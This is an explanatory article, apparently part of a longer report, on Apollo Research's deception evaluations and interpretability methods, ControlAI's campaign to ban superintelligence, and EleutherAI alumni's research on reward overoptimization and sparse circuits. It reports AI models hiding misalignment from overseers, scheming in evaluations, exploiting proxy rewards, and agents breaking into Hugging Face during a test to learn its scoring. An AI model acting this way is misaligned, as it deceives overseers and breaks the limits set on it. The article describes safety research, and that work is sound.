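Apollo is therefore only partly an offshoot of Conjecture. According to Apollo's job advertisement from August 2023, Bushnaq and Braun led the interpretability work, with advice from Sharkey, while Balesni and Scheurer led the evaluations, with advice from Hobbhahn. Conjecture thus mostly influenced the interpretability work. The link to EleutherAI was weaker still, since it came through Conjecture and through Sharkey's help with the sparse autoencoder project on the server.

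### The plan to detect deception

The founders were most worried about a model that seems aligned but hides its misalignment from the people overseeing it. They thought many of the worst outcomes from AI would involve such a model. With a reliable test for such deception, a company could check its model before releasing it, researchers could check whether a proposed fix worked, and lawmakers would have something concrete to respond to.

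Apollo planned to look for deception with both interpretability and behavioural evaluations, which test what a model does. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable model could fool any purely behavioural test, so auditors would eventually need some access to its internals. But interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models. Apollo therefore ran separate teams for the two and hoped to combine their methods later.

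The founders called their approach "narrow and deep", in contrast to that of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for a wider range of dangerous abilities, mostly by observing behaviour. They also promised that if their best tools proved inadequate, they would say so publicly and argue against building potentially dangerous models.

They valued detection because it would let developers try a method, find out that it had failed, and try again before the failure did any harm, but they did not think it would solve alignment. They accepted that their research was itself risky, since someone studying dangerous abilities might create a dangerous model or show others how to. So they preferred to test the separate abilities that deception requires, and said they would keep reviewing whether the information was worth the risk.

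### Grants and secrecy

Conjecture had gone to venture capitalists for money first. Apollo's founders wrote that ideally charities or governments would pay for everything, because a company selling audits has an incentive to please its customers. They had enough money to start but needed another $1.4 million for the first year. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) gives the purpose as research on whether models are aligned and safe, with a focus on interpretability and deception, and lists no conditions. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2,178,700 for general support.

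Apollo had no legal entity of its own at first. It operated under its fiscal sponsor, the non-profit Rethink Priorities, and expected to leave within a year. In its launch post, Apollo said it might become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose.

Apollo's attitude to publishing resembled Conjecture's. The founders said they would control which research they released and promised to publish a policy on this. In the August advertisement, Apollo said its interpretability team was pursuing a new approach that it would not discuss publicly because of possible infohazards. It told applicants only that the daily work would be like that on existing public projects. Apollo may have picked up the habit from Conjecture, but other safety groups also kept some research private, so the resemblance alone doesn't show where it came from.

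The team went on to publish a good deal, including the Local Interaction Basis, a method for finding features that interact with few others. The Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page lists it among its posts. In January 2025 the team released a more radical idea, along with the code.

### From activations to weights

After more work on sparse autoencoders at Apollo, Sharkey and his colleagues saw problems that larger autoencoders would not fix. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder they choose.

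Another problem is that an autoencoder doesn't explain why some features are similar. In one autoencoder, the direction for Einstein was similar to the directions for physics, for German things and for famous people, but an autoencoder treats these as separate items. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that the network processes Einstein with the same machinery it uses for other physics topics. If so, the explanation for the similarity is in the network's weights.

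Sharkey made the same point in episode 41 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Activations are the results of a network's computations, and he wanted to study the computations themselves.

The team's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. It looks for several lists of the same length that add up to the original, each containing one mechanism. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers. APD is meant to gather those weights into one of the lists. Removing that list should change only the outputs that depend on the fact.

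The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons represent three features, illustrates a good split. The layer has a pair of weights for each feature.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Part A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part B | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| Part C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

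The parts add up to the whole layer, and when only feature 1 is active, part A does everything the layer would do. Older methods of splitting a grid of weights can't produce this split, because they find at most as many parts as there are neurons, which here is two. Millidge and Black had applied one of these methods, singular value decomposition, to language models at Conjecture.

APD trains the parts to reduce a loss with three terms, each with its own weighting:

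loss = (difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights) + (difference between the original output and the output of the *k* most important parts) + (complexity of the parts in use)

Without the complexity term, APD could put the whole network into one part. The weights would match and every input would need only one part, but nobody would understand the network any better. Complexity here means rank, roughly the number of independent directions a part reads from and writes to, summed over all layers. Parts A, B and C each have rank one, the lowest possible for a part that does anything.

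At each training step, the computer runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It keeps the *k* parts with the highest estimates, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Over many inputs, each part should specialise in one mechanism.

APD requires its parts to add up to the original weights, which is also meant to prevent feature splitting. It can't add a part without taking that part's weights from another, whereas an autoencoder can always add a narrower feature.

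### Results on toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew, much as Conjecture had tested autoencoders on features it had made up. They also reused a measure from Conjecture's report, the average similarity between each true direction and the learned direction closest to it.

They began with a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions and a larger one that squeezes 40 into 10. APD found a matching part for every feature. The directions were almost exactly right, with average similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect. But the weights in the parts were about 11% too small in the smaller network and 7% too small in the larger. Sparse autoencoders similarly underestimate activations.

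A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that computes 100 functions, one for each input. Each function adds an input to its ReLU, which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged. With only 50 neurons, the network can't have a separate neuron for each function unless it leaves out half the functions. The team allowed for 130 parts, because some stop responding to any input during training, and APD found a part for each of the 100 functions.

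To check that the parts were separate, the team removed half of them at random. The error usually rose only a little if the team spared the parts responsible for the current inputs, but it rose a lot if those were removed too. Some parts also contributed slightly to another function, so the separation was not complete.

The team then split the 50 neurons between two layers. APD still found parts that spanned both layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer can't find, but more of the parts combined two functions.

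These experiments show the idea can work when a network has clear mechanisms, but APD was impractical for larger networks. Each part takes up as much memory as the whole network, so 130 parts need 130 times as much. The results also depended on careful tuning. In particular, researchers had to choose *k*, the number of mechanisms used at once, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put it to Sharkey that APD seemed to work only if a network has one true set of mechanisms for the training to find. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even a network designed by hand may have other descriptions that are equally accurate but longer. On this view, APD looks for the shortest good explanation, which may be the best result possible.

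### The move to Goodfire

Sharkey had recently left Apollo for Goodfire when the interview appeared on 3 June 2025. Braun and Bushnaq had made the same move by 25 June, when the three released an improved method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). Braun and Bushnaq had done most of their work on it at Apollo, according to a footnote. Goodfire has much more money than either of Sharkey's previous employers had when he joined them. It later announced a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

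The new method, SPD, saves memory by splitting each grid of weights into rank-one pieces, which researchers can combine into larger mechanisms afterwards. It also does away with *k*. A small network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for the current input, and SPD multiplies the piece by a random number between that importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays the same, one with importance 0.3 may shrink to as little as 30% of its size, and one with importance 0 may disappear entirely. The output must stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible, so a piece gets a high importance only if the output depends on it.

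SPD removed most of the shrinkage. In the table, a size of 1 means the weights in the parts are as large as the true weights.

| Toy network | Similarity, APD | Similarity, SPD | Size, APD | Size, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

It also succeeded on two kinds of network that Bushnaq and colleagues had found unmanageably difficult with APD.

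In May 2026, the team extended its work to a complete language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) split up a four-layer model trained on part of EleutherAI's Pile. The model has 67 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest in the original Pythia suite. The team did not split the table that converts between tokens and numbers, but divided the remaining weights into 38,912 possible pieces. Only about 10,000 did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

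Random tests can miss a harmful combination of removals, so the latest version, VPD, also searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. After 20 steps of searching, the model's text still made some sense, but after 160 steps the damage was about 30 times greater. The researchers argue that a good explanation need not withstand every such search.

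In other ways the results were encouraging. When the team allowed for up to four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that the method avoids feature splitting. Many pieces had recognisable functions, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". To test directly whether it had understood the weights involved in predicting emoticons, the team edited them by hand and changed the model's predictions.

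The explanation is far from complete. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 scored about 10% on the same measure. It replaced only one layer, while VPD replaced nearly the whole model, but the two models differ so much in size that the figures are hard to compare. VPD also did better than transcoders, a rival method that imitates what each layer does, when each method used its usual training objective, but it no longer had a clear lead when the team trained and tested both on the same objectives.

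Sharkey and Bushnaq still see gaps in the method. They say on MATS's page for prospective research fellows, *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, that they are not confident they have found the right type of description. They now suspect that part of the answer is to describe a network's computations by the curved surfaces they follow, which might be briefer than listing pieces. Conjecture's polytope paper began with much the same question of what the basic units of a network are.

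### Apollo without its interpretability founders

Evaluations, one half of the founding plan, became Apollo's main business. Apollo has found in tests that leading models can scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says that the organization ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. The page describes research on scheming, advice to governments and a monitoring product, but does not mention interpretability.

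Apollo left Rethink Priorities in January 2026, more than two and a half years after its launch, and became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. The company bought its intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer, and the non-profit planned to spend its remaining money on its original mission. The investment firm 50Y led the first round of funding. Charities still pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

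Like Conjecture, Apollo ended up with investors and a product team, but its product is much closer to its research than Conjecture's speech-to-text tool was. The product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and is meant to catch dangerous actions before they cause an incident.

Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the first. If the board grows to six, it will add a second. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats in either case, so they could not outvote the others, but at Conjecture Leahy had been the only director.

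Hobbhahn and Akin still run Apollo, where Charlotte Stix leads governance and Alexander Meinke leads research. The company has opened an office in San Francisco. In October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, including Balesni, who had helped lead the first evaluations. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

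In November 2026 Apollo proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with lasting and deep access to their systems. Its founders had predicted in 2023 that auditors would one day need to see more than a model's behaviour.

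## How did ControlAI grow out of Conjecture?

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for governments to ban superintelligent AI, by which it means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Andrea Miotti, formerly Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, founded it in 2023. Leahy advised it while he ran Conjecture and joined its staff in 2026 when the company closed. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, but no country has passed such a ban.

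### Who founded it?

Some accounts call Leahy a co-founder of ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* (2026), an automated fact-check, rates that claim 95% certain and dates the founding to November 2023, but it relied on a single source, apparently an old version of a Wikipedia article. ControlAI's *About Us*, however, names only Miotti as founder. ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy* credits Leahy with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture, but not ControlAI. The ControlAI Podcast's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* introduced him as Conjecture's chief executive.

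Miotti's old job title comes from a draft Wikipedia article, which is weak evidence, but the two organisations clearly shared people. Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's Refine programme, became a policy researcher at ControlAI. In October 2024 Miotti, Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, a guide to why they think AGI could cause human extinction. Leahy and Alfour also gave evidence to a Canadian House of Commons committee in December 2025, three months before Leahy announced his move.

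It is harder to establish whether the two shared money or offices. Both started in London. Longterm Wiki reports that ControlAI has disclosed no major funders. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, ControlAI lists an address in Washington and names donations as its main source of income. It is unclear who the donors are and whether Conjecture or its investors were ever among them.

### From researchers to politicians

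Leahy and colleagues wrote in November 2022 that they had built Conjecture to work on technical alignment and had at first doubted that coordination, meaning getting other people to develop AI more safely, was achievable. They changed their minds after eight months of dealing with other alignment groups, which were keener to cooperate than they had expected. They found that researchers argued in good faith and were willing to change their views, and that many machine-learning engineers had never heard a strong technical argument for working on alignment.

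At that point the founders were still thinking about debates and workshops for researchers, not yet about asking parliaments for a ban. They didn't explain the next step in the same document, but they had little to show for their research and expected AGI soon, so anything that gave them more time probably looked more valuable than before.

In March 2023, Leahy signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The same year, Miotti argued in TIME that preventing extinction would require strong international coordination. Leahy spoke about the risk at the House of Lords that September.

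By 2022, the founders had noticed that engineers were often unworried because nobody had made the case to them. Miotti, replying to readers' comments on ControlAI's plans, says lack of awareness is also the main obstacle with politicians. He wants lawmakers to know about the risk and to know that their colleagues know, since few politicians like to be the first to raise a strange subject.

### How ControlAI recruits a lawmaker

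ControlAI's method centers on meetings in which a staff member briefs one lawmaker on extinction risk and asks for public support. Lawmakers who agree let ControlAI put their names, and often their photographs, under a campaign statement on its website. Staff can then show the list to the next lawmaker, and lists from one country help them get meetings in another.

Constituents also put pressure on lawmakers through a tool on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that helps people write to their representatives. The group reports that tens of thousands of people have used it to contact theirs. It credits the British signatures partly to the thousands of messages that lawmakers received.

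To find those constituents, ControlAI runs a newsletter, briefs journalists, and helps online creators make videos about superintelligence. It describes its work with creators as briefing and help with production, without mentioning payment. A video made with a campaign's help is partly advertising even if the creator isn't paid, and viewers can take that into account only if the creator tells them about the help.

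According to Miotti, the people who started the briefings had no political connections and at most a few years of policy experience. He attributes their success to a standard process, which the team revises every week based on how the latest meetings went. One reader doubted that a third, fourth or fifth recruit would get as many meetings as the first. Miotti expects later recruits to do at least as well, because they inherit better materials and a longer list of supporters. That is plausible, although the first recruits may already have met the most receptive lawmakers.

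ControlAI reused its campaign materials in Germany. In spring 2026, its *Campaign Statement* for Germany called for Canada, not Germany, to negotiate an international ban, and listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The group had told the Bundestag's register that it spent nothing on lobbying there between February and December 2025, so the work had barely begun.

Miotti has published a plan for a budget of $50 million a year. He compares this with the nearly $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work in 2025, and with a campaign fund of more than $125 million for opposing candidates who favour regulation. The fund's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

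### The summit and the deepfakes

ControlAI aimed its first campaign at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. The group wanted governments to pause AGI development. Leahy, an invited speaker, worried beforehand that the summit would fail to deal with systems more capable than people. The summit produced a joint declaration about the risks but did not result in a pause.

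The group then turned to deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people. The connection with extinction was indirect. TIME summarised Leahy's argument in a headline, saying that to stop AI killing people, governments should first regulate deepfakes. Starting with a harm that everyone can see is a reasonable political strategy, but signing up to stop fake pornography did not mean that a voter endorsed a view about superintelligence.

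Neither campaign appears to have changed any law. ControlAI's own summary of its achievements lists support from senior politicians, viral videos, draft bills and international coalitions, but no enacted laws.

### A ban on superintelligence

The current campaign began in late 2024. Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing superintelligence, in October, and ControlAI started briefing lawmakers in November. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Over 125 British lawmakers supported it by then, up from just over 100 in December 2025, as did more than 30 in Canada.

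The British total includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The House of Commons alone has 650 members. The supporters also did not all sign up to a ban. Sobel, a Labour MP who joined the group, describes its members as recognising superintelligence as a threat to national security and supporting "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". Someone could agree to that and still want companies to build superintelligence under licence.

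The signatures have brought the subject into Parliament. In a Lords debate on AI risks on 8 January 2026, the government replied that people disagree considerably about when superintelligence might arrive (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). It pointed to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for alignment research. Three weeks later, peers debated an international moratorium, and Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support. One peer repeated a comparison with the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

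ControlAI's supporters like this precedent because it shows a country can set a limit before anyone can cross it. Miotti prefers the example of the ozone layer, which began to recover after governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying it. That comparison is weaker, because when they agreed, scientists had already measured the damage and industry could develop substitutes.

ControlAI then drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, let the authorities monitor and restrict work that leads towards it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'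 AI*.

Sobel's bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's help, and ministers refused to back it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that they did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were looking at narrower measures on national security. Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

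### Leahy in Washington

Leahy moved to Washington in 2026 to lead ControlAI's American work as US executive director. The American branch is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity.

Leahy argues that superintelligence should be illegal everywhere, like a weapon too dangerous for anyone to own. A country controls the nuclear weapons it builds, but he thinks it could not control a superintelligence. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) quotes him as saying in an August interview that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary", so the first country to build it would be destroyed like any other. If he is right, no government gains by winning the race, and each has a selfish reason to support a ban. But the argument gives a government no reason to stop if it believes it could control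 the system.

A month later, on 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar released the details on 23 September. Their bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

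ControlAI says it has written a draft bill for the United States, and it works with legislators abroad on bans like the British one. This doesn't show that ControlAI wrote the Sanders bill, which defines superintelligence quite differently from ControlAI's British text.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| ControlAI's home page | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
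| British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can disable or get round the human authorities |
| British shutdown amendment | AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

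The American definition, in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is by far the broadest. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. The British bill avoids this problem by defining the danger, but someone then has to judge whether an unfinished system could overpower the authorities, which is hard to test safely.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In late October, campaigners were still asking members to cosponsor it before the session ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

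ControlAI has also supported the AI Kill Switch Act, a more modest proposal with sponsors from both parties. The bill would let regulators slow a dangerous model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. Companies would have to report certain incidents and keep the evidence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists ControlAI as one of several supporters, so its share of the credit is hard to judge.

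### What critics object to

ControlAI's sharpest critic, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, shares its fears. He has accused its leaders of being consistently deceptive and of strategically conflating extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replied that the accusation was vague, asked for sources, and listed about a dozen occasions on which ControlAI's leaders and allies had spoken publicly about extinction. He added that more than 130 lawmakers had signed statements that mention it.

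This is a good answer for the present campaign, which puts extinction at the top of its home page, but it is less complete for the earlier period. Miotti's list, which he offers only as a selection, includes nothing between October 2023 and October 2024, when the deepfake campaign took place.

Some of the messaging also overstates its evidence. The home page says top experts consider AI "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This seems to refer to the one-sentence statement Leahy and hundreds of others signed in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were ranking priorities, and many may not think the two risks are equally large.

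Other people's coverage can add to the alarm. Ashby's headline calls Leahy a whistleblower, though he was discussing an already public incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Ashby's summary says the agents did it to steal the answers, but METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. ControlAI's own newsletter is more careful about sources. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Miotti, Bilge (2026) is just as worried but cites OpenAI's documents and a Financial Times report.

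Another objection is that the word "superintelligence" is too vague to legislate about. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence* notes that technology companies have turned it into a marketing term. It also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely so that everyone can direct it. His proposal would work only if people could direct superintelligence, and ControlAI denies that they could.

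People who work on AI safety are divided about a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Others are trying to make very capable systems controllable while companies build them, and the British government's alignment fund pays for such research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged governments to oversee AI more closely, a much weaker measure than a ban.

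Miotti says it is unclear whether people should eventually look for a safe way to build superintelligence, but that a worldwide ban has to come first. Another reader asked what would happen if the coalition behind a ban went on to attack other technologies. Miotti agreed that this could happen and would be bad, though better than extinction. He said this risk was one reason ControlAI limits its campaign to superintelligence.

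## Where did EleutherAI's members go next?

Most of the authors whose later jobs are on record stayed in technical work, including three who joined OpenAI or Anthropic. Few EleutherAI members became campaigners, as Leahy did.

### A count of eight careers

The Pile, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia papers have 30 different authors between them. The table covers eight of them.

| Author | Papers | Latest post on record | Kind of destination |
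|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Pile, NeoX | OpenAI, interpretability (2025) | Frontier lab, safety or interpretability |
| Ben Wang | NeoX | OpenAI, language models (2022) | Frontier lab, other work |
| Hailey Schoelkopf | Pythia | Anthropic, team unknown | Frontier lab, work unknown |
| Sid Black | Pile, NeoX | UK AI Security Institute (2026) | Government institute |
| Connor Leahy | Pile, NeoX | ControlAI (2026) | Campaign group |
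| Travis Hoppe | Pile | GroundVue, chief AI officer | Other company |
| Stella Biderman | All three | EleutherAI, executive director | Stayed |
| Shivanshu Purohit | NeoX, Pythia | EleutherAI, head of engineering (2023) | Stayed |

Three of the eight went to frontier labs, but only Gao is known to work there on safety or interpretability. Nobody in the table moved to a university.

The count leaves out the other 22 authors, so it can't show where most authors went. It also favours well-known people, whose jobs are easier to trace, and misses everyone who helped on the server without co-authoring one of these papers. Wang and Purohit may have changed jobs since the dates shown.

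It is also hard to tell who left EleutherAI and who was never really a member. Biderman and colleagues' Pythia paper lists three of its 13 authors only under other institutions, and Purohit under both EleutherAI and Stability AI. Hoppe already worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when the Pile came out. He later spent a year on AI research policy at the White House and became the agency's acting chief AI officer, according to MeriTalk's *CDC Acting CAIO Travis Hoppe Departing*. He has since left the agency, and GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* gives his current job. He might well have had much the same career without EleutherAI.

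### Did four out of five go into alignment?

In a 2022 interview, Leahy said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, and that four of them had gone into alignment. He was defending the group against the charge that it had mainly sped up AI.

Leahy didn't name the five, but EleutherAI's second retrospective describes four departures that fit. Leahy and Black left for Conjecture, Gao went to OpenAI to continue alignment research, and Wang went there to work on language models, so three of the four went on to do alignment work. The fifth may have been Castricato of CarperAI. Including him gives Leahy's figure of four out of five, but only if RLHF counts as alignment research, which people in AI safety dispute.

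The claim is therefore plausible for the people who led the server and built its language models, but much less plausible if "core" includes the image researchers who went to Stability AI.

It is also weak evidence that EleutherAI changed anyone's mind. Leahy, Black and Gao were founders who were already worried about alignment. The server may have given them the skills and reputation to work on it full-time. All three were still working on AI safety or interpretability in 2025 or 2026.

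### Gao on imperfect reward models

At OpenAI, Gao studied a problem that CarperAI also faced. When a language model is trained too much against a reward model, its answers get worse even as their scores rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when this happens.

Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of its choices to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored the results.

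They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-*n*: score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

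Here α is the benefit from optimisation and β is the damage from overdoing it. (This β is not the penalty setting in RLHF.) The table shows best-of-*n* with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table because having more answers to choose from can only raise the highest proxy score. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β would double both the highest gold score and the distance at which it occurs.

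The researchers worked out the best-of-*n* formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict what would happen with up to 60,000. The predictions were accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted after the fact.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller model did.

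In these experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, models trained with and without the penalty did equally well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it fits Castricato's view that early stopping mattered most in practice.

They think most of the damage occurs when the language model starts producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length. The language model then keeps making its answers longer, well after length stops helping. New human feedback on these answers could correct the proxy. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, would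 raise the final score by β*d* log *k*.

The gold model is a weak point because it is also a neural network and may make the same mistakes as the proxies. People also sometimes prefer answers that only look right, and the experiment could not measure this. The language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

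Others have since extended the work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study never found a clear law for the amount of preference data, which is what developers would most want to know when deciding how many people to hire.

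### Gao on models made mostly of zeros

Gao used sparse autoencoders to look for features in a model that had already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead tried to train a model that was simpler from the start.

In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Gao's team trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The team kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

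The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, it looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

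One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one. But in 100 tokens, two brackets give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers could then look for.

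Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If this worked on larger models, researchers could use it to study one important behaviour, such as deception, without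 explaining the whole model.

Other researchers have used the model weights, circuits and viewing code that OpenAI released. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of Gao's models and in EleutherAI's smallest Pythia model. Many of the non-zero weights in the sparse model could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

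### Black at the AI Security Institute

Sid Black went from Conjecture to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). MATS's profile of Black describes him as a research scientist there and a co-founder of both EleutherAI and Conjecture, while AISI's staff page lists him as a research engineer. The MATS profile uses the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, so Black probably joined before the name changed in February 2025.

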